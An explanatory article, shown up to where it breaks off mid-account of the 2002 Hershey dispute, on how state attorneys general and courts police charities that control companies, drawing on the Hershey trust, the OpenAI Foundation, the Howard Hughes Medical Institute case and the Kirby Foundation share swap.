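# How state attorneys general and courts enforce a charity's purpose when it controls a valuable company

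## What does it mean for a charity to control a company?

In the United States, a few charities own enough shares, or the right kind of shares, to decide who runs a large company. The Milton Hershey School Trust in Pennsylvania, which pays for a boarding school for poor children, controls the Hershey Company, the chocolate maker. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls the business that makes ChatGPT. Many American hospitals and health insurers began as nonprofits, and some of their boards later sold them or turned them into for-profit businesses, a change that lawyers call a conversion.

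A charity has no shareholders who could object when its managers sell a company it controls or give up some of that control. The main outside check is the state attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, who can take the charity to court. The strength of that check depends partly on what needs protecting. Even a sale at full price can defeat the charity's purpose in owning the company.

### Charitable purposes and the two legal forms

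Every charity's founding document commits it to a charitable purpose, or mission, that benefits the public. Not every good cause qualifies, and American law still uses a list that goes back to an English statute of 1601. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff 2008), a study of the Hershey trust by two law professors, gives the modern version: relieving poverty, advancing knowledge or education, advancing religion, promoting health, governmental purposes, and anything else that benefits the community.

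The last item is broad. A school for poor children fits easily under poverty and education, but OpenAI's purpose is a much stranger one to ask a court to enforce. *An Open Letter*, by Not For Private Gain, quotes it from the nonprofit's articles of incorporation: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI uses "artificial general intelligence" to mean AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

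Charities come in two main legal forms. In a charitable trust, a founder gives property to trustees, who hold legal title to it and must use it for the purpose written in the trust deed. A deed can set narrow limits. The one Milton and Catherine Hershey signed on November 15, 1909, restricted admission to their school to "poor, healthy, white, male orphans." The racial limit ended in 1970, and the limit to boys ended in 1976, when a county judge approved the Milton Hershey School's *Second Restated Deed of Trust* (1976).

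A nonprofit corporation owns its property, and a board of directors runs the corporation. *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets* (Carlson and Calder, 2018), a chapter in a handbook for attorneys general, describes the restriction that defines this form. The corporation may not issue stock, pay dividends or pass its profits to the people in charge, although it may pay them reasonable salaries. OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit corporation in 2015.

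Whether a charity is a trust or a corporation matters less for outside enforcement than one might expect. Far more charities are corporations, but Klick and Sitkoff note that the rules for supervising them grew out of trust law and that courts ordinarily apply the same principles to both forms.

Despite its name, a public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with shareholders. Its directors must balance the shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, while the charity that controls it remains a nonprofit corporation.

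### What trustees and directors owe the charity

Trustees and directors manage property for the benefit of others, and they owe the charity fiduciary duties, which require them to act loyally and carefully. Trust lawyers speak mainly of loyalty, which bars trustees from using their position for their own benefit, and prudence, which sets the standard of care. For directors, Carlson and Calder describe a duty of care, which means making informed decisions, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the charity ahead of one's own finances. They add a duty of obedience, which requires directors to follow the law, the governing documents and the mission, and which comes closest to a legal promise that the charity's purpose will survive.

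Under the business judgment rule, which generally covers nonprofit directors too, courts accept a board's decision even if it turns out to be wrong, as long as the board acted with ordinary prudence and reasonably believed that the decision served the corporation. The rule probably protects a board that took a disappointing price after a careful auction, but it does not protect one that quietly sold to its chairman's cousin.

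Prudent trustees are supposed to spread their investments, which is awkward for a charity with one very large holding. Klick and Sitkoff illustrate the reason with ten imaginary companies that have the same expected return and risk. If the companies' returns vary independently, a portfolio of all ten has the same expected return as a holding in one, with a tenth of the variance. An investor who owns only one therefore bears extra risk without any extra expected return. Klick and Sitkoff write that modern trust law has come to treat failing to diversify as close to a breach of duty in itself. The standard rule makes an exception when, because of special circumstances, staying concentrated better serves the trust's purposes.

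So a trustee's ordinary duty favors selling the company, unless controlling it serves the charity's purpose in a way that the money from a sale would not. Trustees who keep control must use their votes. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most states have adopted in some version, they must choose directors who will manage the business in the best interests of the beneficiaries.

### Control with a minority of the shares

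A share usually carries a claim on the company's value and a vote in the election of its directors, but the two can come in different proportions. In a hypothetical company with 100 shares, a charity holds 30 shares with ten votes each, and other investors hold 70 with one vote each.

| | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes | Part of the value | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | 30 | 10 | 300 | 30% | 81% |
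| Other investors | 70 | 1 | 70 | 70% | 19% |

If the company pays out $1,000 in dividends, the charity gets $300. When the shareholders elect directors by majority vote, the charity picks the whole board and, through the board, the company's managers. It can also reject any buyer.

A charity can keep this kind of control even as its share of the company shrinks considerably. Suppose the company raises money by selling another 100 one-vote shares to the public. The charity now owns 15% of the company but still casts 300 of 470 votes, or 64%. It keeps its majority until outsiders own 300 shares, when its own 30 shares are one eleventh of the total. The Hershey trust has an arrangement of this type. In 2002 it held 32% of the company's shares and 77% of the votes.

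A charity can also hold a special class of shares that gives it the right to appoint directors, regardless of how much of the company's value it owns. The OpenAI Foundation controls its company through this kind of right.

A charity can control a valuable company and still have very little income. The OpenAI Foundation reported gross receipts of $691,271 on its 2024 tax return, although it controlled the maker of ChatGPT that year.

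The other investors are buying into a company whose majority vote belongs to a charity with a different goal from theirs. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) warned prospective buyers of OpenAI shares that a charity would ultimately control the company and that the legal questions this raises are unresolved.

### Why the attorney general speaks for the public

In an ordinary company, shareholders can vote out bad directors, sue them, or sell their shares to someone who will. A large shareholder is often the best monitor because it has the most to lose. Klick and Sitkoff point out that when that shareholder is a charity, the trustees who cast its votes have none of their own money at stake and answer to no owner. Jones raises the same concern in *Enterprise Foundations*, asking who makes sure that a charity that owns a business uses its control for the public benefit and not for profit.

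In a private trust, such as one that a parent sets up for a child, the child is a named beneficiary who wants the money and can sue a careless trustee. A charitable trust serves a purpose that belongs to nobody in particular. Even a pupil who lives at the Hershey school is not a beneficiary in this sense. People who receive help from a charity are "conduits of the social benefits to the public", according to a treatise on nonprofit law that Klick and Sitkoff quote. The Hershey Trust Company, the trustee, writes in *Over 120 Years of Strength, Heritage and Stability* on its website that the trust's purpose is to house and educate "an indefinite class of poor children".

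OpenAI is an extreme example. The Delaware Department of Justice's press release *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Eight billion people cannot jointly hire a lawyer, so one elected state official represents them in law, although most of them live outside Delaware.

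English courts began to enforce charitable trusts in the fifteenth century, according to Carlson and Calder, and the attorney general, as the Crown's lawyer, gradually became their main guardian. In theory, the king protected subjects who could not protect themselves, a role that lawyers still call *parens patriae*, "parent of the country". American courts at first refused to recognize any such authority without a statute. In 1844, the Supreme Court held in *Vidal v. Girard's Executors* that charitable trusts were enforceable even without one, and in most states the attorney general took on the job of enforcing them. But the common law gave attorneys general no routine way to find out what charities were doing. In 1943, New Hampshire passed the first law requiring charitable trusts to register and report.

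Today the attorney general's role covers charities of every legal form. A draft from the American Law Institute, excerpted in The ALI Adviser, describes the limits of that role. The institute is a body of judges, lawyers and professors that writes influential summaries of American law. Under the draft, the attorney general does not own or manage a charity's assets. Where the law leaves a decision to the board's discretion, the attorney general may not substitute a different judgment. The attorney general's formal power is to bring the matter to a court.

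Carlson and Calder write that in most states only the attorney general has the power and standing (the legal right to bring a particular claim to court) to pursue misuse of charitable funds or a breach of duty by directors. A few other people can sue in some circumstances, but if the attorney general decides not to act, there is often nobody else to bring the case.

### Why such charities are rare in the United States

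Charities that control large companies are more common in Europe, where the best-known example is the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk. They are rarer in the United States largely because the Tax Reform Act of 1969 limited the business holdings of private foundations, which are charities that typically get their money from one donor, family or company.

According to the IRS, the federal tax agency, Congress worried that a business owner could move shares into a foundation and keep controlling the business through it. The law professor Evelyn Brody (2004) writes that Congress also worried that such a foundation might focus more on supporting the company than on its own charitable work.

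Under section 4943 of the Internal Revenue Code, a private foundation and its insiders (mainly its large donors, its managers and their families) may together hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock. The limit rises to 35% if someone unconnected with the foundation has effective control of the company. The foundation owes a tax of 10% of the value of any excess stock for each year, and then 200% if it still has the excess when the IRS issues its notice or assesses the first tax. A foundation with $1 billion of excess stock would owe $100 million a year and then $2 billion, so in practice the tax forces it to sell. A foundation that receives shares as a gift has five years to get rid of the excess, and the IRS may grant five more for an unusually large and complicated gift. Foundations that already had big stakes in 1969 got between ten and twenty years.

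The limit does not apply to stakes of up to 2% or to a "functionally related" business, roughly one whose activity itself carries out the foundation's purpose. In 2018 Congress added what tax lawyers call the Newman's Own exception, after the food company that the actor Paul Newman left to charity. A foundation may now keep a company if it owns all of the voting stock, did not buy its stake, and receives all of the company's net operating income every year. Most of the foundation's board must also be people who are not directors or officers of the company. Because the foundation must own all of the voting stock, a company that has sold voting shares to outside investors cannot qualify.

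The Hershey trust avoided the 1969 limit in a different way. The limit applies to private foundations, and the law automatically counts a school as a public charity instead. The trust is a school's endowment rather than a school, so Congress created another category, the "supporting organization", for charities that operate in close association with a public charity. Brody reports that Congress had the Hershey trust in mind, and the committee reports on the bill gave it as an example. She writes that big foundations had to sell their majority stakes, while the Hershey trust came under no federal pressure to diversify.

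In 2006, Congress extended the limit to some supporting organizations. It made an exception for certain holdings that an organization had kept since November 2005 for the benefit of the community at the direction of a state attorney general. Two years later, Klick and Sitkoff still described the Hershey trust as exempt.

The same distinction determines which rules apply to OpenAI's nonprofit. When OpenAI, Inc. changed its name to the OpenAI Foundation in 2025, some commentators took it for a private foundation. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* concludes that it still qualifies as a public charity, so the 20% limit does not apply to it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes that the rule requiring private foundations to pay out 5% a year does not apply to it either.

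The 1969 federal rule that forces most large donors' foundations to give up control of companies therefore doesn't apply to either charity. Their own boards and state law mostly determine whether they keep their companies and on what terms they may give up control. State officials have few earlier cases to guide them because the rule left few charities in control of companies.

### Price, purpose and control

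People may object to a charity's deal for quite different reasons. When Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed OpenAI's restructuring, she had three concerns: that OpenAI's public safety mission should come first, that the nonprofit should keep control of the company, and that the nonprofit should get fair treatment, both in money and in access to the technology.

Price is the easiest to put before a court, because an expert witness can testify about it with numbers. Suppose ordinary shares in the invented company trade at $100, and a buyer who wants to run it would pay $130 for each of the charity's 30. The extra $30 is a control premium, the amount a buyer adds for shares that carry control. If the charity's board sells at $100, it gives away $900. Ensuring that a charity receives and keeps fair value is called *asset protection*.

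If the board gets the full $130, the charity loses no money, but the sale may still harm its purpose, depending on what the company was for. If the charity exists to run a school and the company makes chocolate, the company is a source of money, and $3,900 in other investments may pay for the school just as well or better. The Hershey deed leaves the trustees free to sell. The American Law Institute gives an example modeled on Hershey, in which a school's board may sell its controlling stake to diversify because keeping the company for the good of the town is not among the school's charitable purposes.

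But sometimes the charity's purpose is about the business itself, as with a nonprofit hospital or a nonprofit founded to develop a technology safely. A buyer can pay the charity the full price and then run the business for profit, and no amount of money would make up for that. *Mission protection* means ensuring that the business continues to be run for the charitable purpose.

Control falls between the two because a buyer would pay for it and the charity uses it to steer the company. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's original plan to end the nonprofit's control, argued that control over how the technology develops was so important to the mission that giving it up at any price would breach the directors' duties. One reply is that control is only a means to the mission, and a board might honestly conclude that a very large endowment would do more for humanity than keeping control.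 The business judgment rule gives that reply some force. The reply is weaker for a charity whose stated purpose is to make sure a particular technology turns out well, because grants from outside may have little influence on the companies that build it.

A charity can also keep control and still fail to protect its mission. The invented charity can hold on to its 81% and elect directors who care only about profit. Its votes protect the mission only if somebody at the charity is willing to use them against the company's financial interest. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that critics doubt anyone would do this at OpenAI, where essentially the same people sit on the boards of the charity and the company.

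## What can an attorney general and a court do?

An attorney general can seldom cancel a charity's deal alone. The office has to persuade the charity's board or a judge, and much of that work happens before trial.

### From notice to trial

The invented charity described earlier has 30 high-vote shares, for which a buyer would pay $130 each. Suppose its board agrees to sell them for $100 each to a company that the charity's chairman partly owns.

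The attorney general first has to learn of the sale. Some states require the charity to send written notice before it completes such a sale. Elsewhere the attorney general may hear of it from a newspaper, an unhappy employee or a rival bidder. The attorney general's lawyers then ask for the contract, the board's minutes, any valuation and the chairman's messages to the buyer, and they can usually back the request with a subpoena.

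An outside expert estimates what an independent buyer would pay and, in this example, reports that the charity is about to lose $900. This work is expensive for a real company. California's Corporations Code section 5919 requires a nonprofit that wants to sell a health facility to reimburse the attorney general for outside contractors and the other direct costs of the review.

The charity and the attorney general then negotiate. The attorney general can ask for a higher price, a new auction, independent directors, or promises about how the buyer will run the business. The threat of delay gives the attorney general leverage, because a buyer with financing in place doesn't want to spend months in court. The charity has leverage too, because the attorney general might lose. If they reach an agreement, the attorney general may state in writing that the office does not object, usually on conditions,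 as Delaware's did for OpenAI in 2025.

Such a statement is not a court ruling, but even silence can have legal effect. Under the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), an attorney general who does not challenge a deal in which directors had a personal interest effectively ratifies it on behalf of the public.

If the talks fail, the attorney general files a complaint or petition. A trial may be a year away, and by then the buyer could have merged the company into its own business. So the attorney general often asks at once for a preliminary injunction, a court order that halts an act until the court decides the case. Judges generally consider whether the attorney general will probably win, whether the charity would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair, and whether that harm outweighs the harm that delay would cause everyone else.

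An injunction requires irreparable harm, so a bad price is a fairly weak reason for one, since somebody can pay the shortfall later. Losing control of a business that carries out the charity's mission is a stronger reason, because the charity may never get it back. An injunction can also end a deal in practice, because buyers rarely wait for a trial. A preliminary injunction held up the Hershey sale in 2002.

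### Where a deal needs approval

Whether the attorney general has to go to court at all depends on the state and on the kind of charity.

California has the most detailed rules of the three states that matter most here. Its Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act requires charities to register and report to the attorney general, who can investigate and sue them. Corporations Code section 5913 also requires a charitable corporation to give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets. Sales in the ordinary course of its activities need no notice, and the attorney general can waive the requirement.

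The charity must give notice of the sale, but it does not need permission. Once the 20-day notice period ends, it can complete the sale unless a court stops it. Twenty days is very little time to value a company worth billions, so a serious review depends on the charity coming forward earlier or agreeing to wait. Under the California Attorney General's regulations, some of the state's claims expire two years after the charity files the notice.

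The words "all or substantially all" may leave a gap. A charity that keeps its shares but gives up their extra votes could argue that it has disposed of very little, although it has lost control of the company.

Hospitals face a stricter rule. California's Corporations Code section 5914 requires a nonprofit that operates or controls a health facility to obtain the attorney general's written consent before it transfers a material amount of its assets to a for-profit business. A refusal blocks the deal, so the charity, rather than the attorney general, has to go to court.

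Delaware's attorney general relies largely on the common law, the rules judges have developed case by case. Outside health care, no general statute requires a charity to get the attorney general's approval before selling a company. An attorney general who objects must sue in the Court of Chancery, which sits without a jury and hears most major disputes about Delaware corporations. Delaware's authority extends to charities that are only incorporated there, which is how the state came to review OpenAI, a business based in California.

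In Pennsylvania, the main forum is the Orphans' Court, a division of the county trial courts that supervises charitable trusts and is named for its original role of protecting orphans' property. Under the state's nonprofit law, a charity may not divert property from its charitable purpose without an order from this court. The attorney general represents the public in these cases, but the judge decides whether to approve the diversion.

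Selling an investment and keeping the money for the same purpose is not ordinarily a diversion. Pennsylvania trustees with a power of sale can therefore often sell without asking anyone, and an attorney general who wants to stop them has to petition the court, as in the Hershey case.

### What a court can order

If the attorney general wins before the sale closes, the judge can issue a permanent injunction against it. After closing, the judge can rescind the sale, so that the buyer returns the shares and the charity returns the money. Rescission gets harder over time, as the buyer merges departments, sells divisions and borrows against the company.

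An accounting requires trustees to list and justify what they received, spent and still hold. It is useful when the attorney general suspects a loss but cannot yet trace it.

A court can also impose what trust lawyers call a surcharge, an order that trustees or directors repay the losses their breach of duty caused. In the invented case, the surcharge would be $900. Board members who give away $5 billion of a company's value cannot pay it back, so for the largest charities a surcharge serves mostly to deter carelessness, not to recover the loss.

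Removing the people responsible at least protects the charity from their future decisions. In an ordinary company, a judge would usually leave removal to the shareholders. A charity has no shareholders, and in *Kirby* the Delaware Supreme Court wrote that Delaware courts have both the power and the duty to remove "a faithless fiduciary". The court saw a particular need for removal where the people who elect the fiduciary are close associates or are tainted themselves.

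A charity's purpose can become impossible even though nobody has done anything wrong. A court can then redirect the property to a similar purpose under the doctrine of *cy pres*, from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible". A classic example is *Jackson v. Phillips*, a Massachusetts case of 1867. A donor had left money to turn public opinion against slavery and to help fugitive slaves. The country abolished slavery before the case was over, so the court redirected the money to educating freed slaves and helping poor Black residents of Boston.

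Courts can usually change a charity's purpose under cy pres only if the original purpose has become impossible, impracticable or unlawful, though many states now also allow it if the purpose has become wasteful. A board cannot invoke cy pres merely because it has found a better use for the money. Otherwise, any charity with a valuable company could sell it, announce a more ambitious purpose and ask a judge to approve the change.

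### How a court chose Howard Hughes's successors

In 1984, a Delaware court went beyond the usual scope of these orders and appointed the entire board of a charity that owned one of the country's largest defense contractors.

Howard Hughes, the aviator and industrialist, created the Howard Hughes Medical Institute in 1953 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation for medical research. He gave it all the stock of Hughes Aircraft and made himself its sole trustee. *The Richest* (Brinkley, 1986), a New York Times article, describes the arrangement as a tax dodge that also placated the Air Force, which was threatening to cancel Hughes's contracts. The institute began with an $18 million debt. Most of what it received from Hughes Aircraft in its first decade went back to Hughes's own tool company through leases and repayments. In its first full year, it spent less than $45,000 on research.

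The institute's certificate of incorporation provided that Hughes would name his successor or decide how to choose one. He died in April 1976 without doing either. An executive committee he had appointed, dominated by his lawyer Chester Davis and his longtime employee Bill Gay, kept running the institute.

In 1978 Delaware's attorney general and William Lummis, who was administering Hughes's estate in Delaware, asked the Court of Chancery to name a new trustee. The committee responded by amending the certificate to abolish the office of trustee and put itself in charge.

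In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed Lummis from the case. The court held that Hughes's position at the institute was not property his estate could inherit. It also held that only the attorney general could sue to enforce a charitable trust, because charities would face endless lawsuits if anyone who might benefit from them could sue. After that, the challenge to the committee depended on the attorney general.

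The trial was about one sentence in the bylaws, which allowed the committee to exercise the trustee's powers if there was no trustee. If Hughes had adopted that sentence, the committee's amendment was valid. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1984), Hughes signed a resolution adopting the bylaws on March 18, 1971, but Davis first proposed the sentence in a memo dated April 5. The sentence was in the copy that Hughes's secretary, Nadine Henley, sent out in July. She was sure that someone must have told her Hughes approved, but she could not remember who.

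Hughes lived in near-total isolation and communicated through a handful of aides, so nobody could simply have asked him. Henley had not seen him in person since 1961. A year before the disputed sentence appeared, Hughes had forced two men off the committee because of a similar sentence. By the time of the trial, Davis was dead and a stroke had left Henley unable to speak.

The burden of proof nearly decided the case. Because the sentence had stood in the official records for almost five years while Hughes was alive, there was a legal presumption that he had adopted it. Charles Oberly, by then the attorney general, had to prove it more likely than not that Hughes had not. Chancellor Grover Brown decided that Oberly had met this burden, but was "not particularly happy" about it. The committee argued that it could amend the certificate anyway, as the only governing body left. Brown answered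 that Hughes had given the committee the job of managing the institute, not of deciding who would control it.

The amendment was therefore void, the office of trustee was vacant, and the court had to fill it. Brown wrote that he shared Hughes's distaste for having a Delaware court do this. Brinkley reports that the attorney general got to choose half of the new board and the institute (HHMI) the other half, and that those trustees then chose a ninth. Bartholomew Dalton, the 30-year-old deputy who handled the case, looked for candidates in published lists of the country's richest and most influential people. HHMI says the court appointed the first eight trustees for life.

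The court compromised by accepting four of the institute's nominees, who are listed in Cahill (1985), a memo from the institute's research director. Two of them, Gay and George Thorn, were members of the committee whose amendment the court had just struck down.

In January 1985 the new trustees concluded that their legal duty to invest prudently required them to diversify, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM to Purchase Hughes Aircraft* (1985). That June, after bids from Ford and Boeing, they accepted General Motors' offer of $2.7 billion in cash plus stock worth an estimated $2.5 billion. The price was nearly 20 times Hughes Aircraft's annual profit, while many of its competitors were worth 10 to 15 times theirs. Research spending rose from $56 million in 1983 to a planned $180 million or more in 1986.

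Outside enforcement partly succeeded here. Without the lawsuit, the executive committee would probably have kept control of the institute and its company, although Hughes had only appointed it to manage them. But the court didn't order the sale, set the price or tell the trustees how much to spend on research.

The Internal Revenue Service had long argued that the institute did too little research to justify its tax status, and the Los Angeles Times reported that this dispute would eventually have forced a sale too. According to Wernick's company history, *Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, the institute settled in 1987 by paying $35 million and promising an extra $500 million of research over ten years. The institute's spending had begun to rise well before the ruling, and Brinkley writes that its officers hoped the extra research would impress the judge.

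The sale also raised no conflict between money and mission, because the institute existed to do medical research, not to make radar. The court could choose new trustees only because Hughes had not named a successor. If he had named a mediocre one in 1971, the attorney general would have had to prove that this person had breached a duty.

### How judges review a board's decision

When a board clearly has the authority to act, the result often depends on how closely the judge examines its decision and which side has the burden of proof. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* explains that Delaware courts start by asking whether the directors were disinterested and independent. If they were, the business judgment rule protects them. If conflicts left no independent majority, the court applies the entire fairness test, which covers both the process behind the deal and its price. Courts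 use an intermediate test, "enhanced scrutiny", for recurring situations in which directors may face subtler conflicts.

Traditional trust law is stricter and comes close to banning trustees from doing business with their own trust. Even a fair deal can be canceled unless the beneficiaries agreed to it after full disclosure or a court approved it on their behalf.

| Who made the decision | Standard | Who has to prove what |
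|---|---|---|
| Independent directors of a nonprofit corporation | Business judgment rule | The attorney general must prove that the directors broke a duty |
| Directors with a personal interest | Entire fairness | The directors must prove a fair process and a fair price |
| An independent committee, on a deal in which other directors have an interest | Unsettled in Delaware, but stricter than for an ordinary company | The attorney general has at least the burden of proof |
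| A trustee who has a personal interest | Strict trustee standard | The trustee must prove fairness and informed consent, or win a court's approval |

In the invented case, the chairman's stake in the buyer makes the sale suspect. If independent directors studied the sale and approved it without the chairman, the attorney general would have to prove that something was wrong with it. If every director owned part of the buyer, the directors would have to justify the missing $900. A well-advised board therefore sets up an independent committee before it signs anything.

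### The Kirby Foundation's share swap

The *Kirby* case tested these rules. Fred M. Kirby, who made a fortune from five-and-dime stores, founded the F.M. Kirby Foundation in 1931 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. By 1985 his grandson, also called Fred, was president of the foundation's board and chairman of Alleghany, a holding company. The foundation owned 15% of Alleghany, and those shares made up 80% of its assets. Because the family also held large blocks of Alleghany shares, the 1969 tax law required the foundation to cut its stake to 2% by 1986.

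Alleghany owned American Express shares that had risen sharply in value. The tax code allowed it to trade them for the foundation's Alleghany shares without paying about $26 million in capital gains tax. But Kirby led both organizations, his brother sat on both boards, and all four of the foundation's directors (Kirby and his three siblings) owned Alleghany stock.

Harry Weyher, the foundation's longtime lawyer, negotiated on its behalf but had no authority to look for other buyers. Alleghany's bankers at Merrill Lynch wanted a discount because the foundation had to sell, while Weyher wanted a premium because Alleghany stood to save so much tax. After several weeks they settled on market prices, and the foundation swapped 1,118,826 Alleghany shares for 2,062,940 American Express shares without ever asking an investment bank whether the deal was fair.

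The lawsuit grew out of a family quarrel. Like many nonprofit corporations, the foundation had members who elected its directors. Kirby had been the only member for years, and in 1984 he secretly made his wife and four children members. His siblings tried to replace them in 1986. Kirby's family then voted the siblings off the board, and the siblings sued. Oberly joined them in opposing Kirby and also challenged the share swap, which the siblings had approved as directors.

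Oberly asked the court to appoint enough independent directors to end the family's control, and to have an investment bank examine the price on the new directors' behalf. He did not ask it to undo the swap or remove anyone. The Supreme Court found this request hard to reconcile with his accusations, since it would have left in office the directors he accused of disloyalty.

He also argued for the strict trustee standard because charitable trusts and charitable corporations exist for the same purpose. The court refused because Kirby's grandfather could have set up a trust but chose a corporation, with its "far more flexible and adaptable" rules. So the legal form of a charity matters in Delaware, at least for self-dealing, but the court doubted that it mattered very much. It wrote that even in a trust case, the attorney general could not simply cancel the deal, and the trustees could try to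 prove that it was in the beneficiaries' best interests.

Since all four directors had a personal interest in the swap, they had to prove its entire fairness. The trial judge dismissed the case after five days of Oberly's evidence, before the directors had presented any, and the Supreme Court held that Oberly's witnesses and documents had shown the swap to be fair.

The court was satisfied with the process because Weyher had bargained hard for more than a month. It judged the price by comparing the swap with the alternatives. A large public sale would have pushed the share price down, and a private buyer would have demanded a discount because the shares were hard to resell. Oberly argued that a fair price would have included part of Alleghany's $26 million tax saving. The court disagreed, holding that any price above the foundation's next best option was fair.

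That is a generous test for directors with a conflict. Alleghany could get its tax saving only by dealing with the foundation, and an independent negotiator might have held out for a share of that saving. The court answered that Weyher had already used this leverage to raise Alleghany's offer from a discount to the market price. A board that sold actual control at the market price would probably have more trouble, because the court acknowledged that buyers pay extra for a controlling block.

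Oberly's other complaints also failed. The foundation's certificate required at least three members, but Kirby had served alone for eleven years. The court agreed that this broke the rules and thought a timely lawsuit would have succeeded, but Kirby had already filled the vacancies. It also found nothing wrong with his voting the foundation's shares to elect himself to the boards of Alleghany and other companies, since the foundation had suffered no harm. The foundation's assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million in 23 years, partly because of a bequest, and its annual grants had grown from $200,000 to $8 million.

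The members also did not have to approve the swap as a sale of "substantially all" of the foundation's assets, even though it involved about 80% of them. The court considered both the size of the deal and how much it changed the foundation's activities. The foundation held securities and gave away the profits, and it continued to do so with different securities. By that reasoning, selling a company whose work was itself the charity's mission would be a much more fundamental change.

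An attorney general can also rely on the opinion in such a case. It holds that people who control a charity have a "special duty" to advance its goals and protect its assets, and that an act that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is beyond the corporation's powers, even if independent directors approve it. The Kirby Foundation's purposes were so broad that a swap of shares could hardly threaten them. An attorney general would have a stronger argument if the charity's purpose were narrower, but would still have to show a clear threat to it.

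## How was the Hershey sale stopped in 2002?

In 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, stopped the sale of the Hershey chocolate company without having to prove that the sale would harm the school the company funded. He won a preliminary injunction, and the school's trustees gave up the sale two weeks later, so no court decided whether they had the right to sell.

### The school, the company and the town

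Judge Warren Morgan of the Orphans' Court in Dauphin County heard the case first. The appeal court attached his ruling to its opinion, *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (Colins, 2002), and the two rulings are the main legal record of the dispute.

Milton Hershey and his wife created the trust in 1909. In 1918, he added most of his fortune to it, including the controlling shares in his company. The Hershey Trust Company managed the trust, and the same people sat on its board and the school's. Hershey also left the trust company's stock to the trust, so the board in effect elected itself.

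Milton Hershey had built a town around his factory, with a bank, a hotel, a theater and homes for many of his workers. Gadsden, in *The Hershey Power Play* (2002), put the town's population at 13,000 and the company's workforce at 6,200. Every board member lived in or near the town until the 1980s, but by 2002 only four of the 17 did.

The trust had become much richer than the school needed. In 1999 the trustees asked Morgan to let them spend $25 million of the trust's income each year on an institute to train teachers of at-risk children. This was a cy pres request, so they had to show that the original purpose could no longer use all the money. Two senior officers swore that the accumulated income was "more than sufficient" to run the school forever. Morgan turned them down because he thought the institute was too far from what the Hersheys had wanted, and three years later he used the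 officers' statements against the sale.

### What Fisher's office had advised

The trustees had reason to worry about owning so much of one company. In a newspaper interview quoted in Brody's *Whose Public?*, the trust's leaders recalled that Hershey had cut its dividend in the 1970s. The trustees of the time had to sell land to pay the school's bills, and enrollment fell.

In December 2001 the board met with a deputy attorney general who had been investigating complaints of mismanagement and conflicts of interest. According to Gadsden, the deputy encouraged the trustees to diversify. Brody writes that they took this as a warning that they might face a claim for breach of duty if they did not consider selling control. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Klick and Sitkoff, that Fisher's office had urged diversification but had not advocated a sale of the company. Fisher later said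 much the same, and complained that the trustees should have called him to check his position.

So his office had recommended the goal, but there is no good evidence that it recommended this way of reaching it. The trustees could instead have sold roughly half of the trust's shares and still kept control of the company. The trust owned about 31% of the company, and Brody reports that under the company's rules, the trust's ten-vote shares would turn into ordinary ones only if its stake fell below 15%. Such a sale would have cut Hershey stock from about 59% of the trust's assets to a little under 30%.

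The trustees wanted to go further and sell the whole stake. If they were going to lose control anyway, it made sense to find a buyer who would pay extra for it. In March 2002 they voted 15–2 to explore a sale. In May they rejected the company's offer to buy back all their shares over three to five years, because the price might fall in the meantime.

The plan became public on July 25. In a press release quoted by Education Week (2002), the trust said it was acting "to comply with its fiduciary responsibilities to diversify and protect the assets". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Major Stockholder Explores Hershey Sale* (2002), Hershey's chief executive, Richard Lenny, would have preferred to keep the company independent but agreed to help find a buyer.

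### Fisher's petition and the trustees' answer

Residents held a rally and put up "Derail the Sale" signs, and six former trustees spoke out against the sale. Fisher, the Republican candidate for governor that November, and his Democratic opponent, Ed Rendell, both opposed it too. On August 6, Fisher met several trustees and urged them to find another way to diversify. The next day, the board decided to continue with its plan to sell.

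On August 12 Fisher petitioned the Orphans' Court to order the trustees to explain why a sale should not need the court's approval. He argued, in a passage Brody quotes at length, that the general public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. Because the attorney general represents the public, he said, his office had to protect people from "any social and economic disadvantages" that a charity's activities might cause them. A buyer might close plants or move the company away, and the area would then lose jobs, related businesses and tax revenue.

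Fisher conceded in the same petition that a sale would probably increase the value of the trust, and he did not claim that the school would have to teach fewer children. He was defending the interest of the town, which was not the charity named in the deed.

Fisher also acknowledged in the petition that existing law required trustees to decide in the best interests of the trust, and said he was seeking legislation to make them consider the community as well. This was an awkward admission to make to a judge, because it suggested that he might not win under existing law.

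His main precedent was *Pruner's Estate* (1957), a Pennsylvania Supreme Court case about land left for an orphans' home. Heirs had tried to end the trust because no children had lived there for seven years. The court held that the case could not proceed without the attorney general, because otherwise nobody would represent the public. Gadsden points out that the decision established the attorney general's right to take part in the case but did not settle which interests the office could defend.

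The trustees answered that a charitable trust benefits the public through its specific purpose, which in this case was raising and educating poor children. They said Pennsylvanians had no claim to the business that the trust's investments happened to bring to their town. They argued that Fisher, by adding the town as a beneficiary, was carrying out "his own form of 'cy pres'" and taking value away from the school.

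The text of the deed supported the trustees' case. It gave them "full power and authority to invest" in any securities they considered safe, and Gadsden notes that it never mentioned the company by name. State law also allowed trustees to sell trust property unless the deed said otherwise. The trustees had evidence that Milton Hershey himself had been willing to give up control. On October 25, 1929, his company signed an agreement to merge with Kraft-Phenix Cheese and Colgate-Palmolive-Peet, which would have left the trust without a majority of the votes. The stock market crashed four days later and the merger collapsed.

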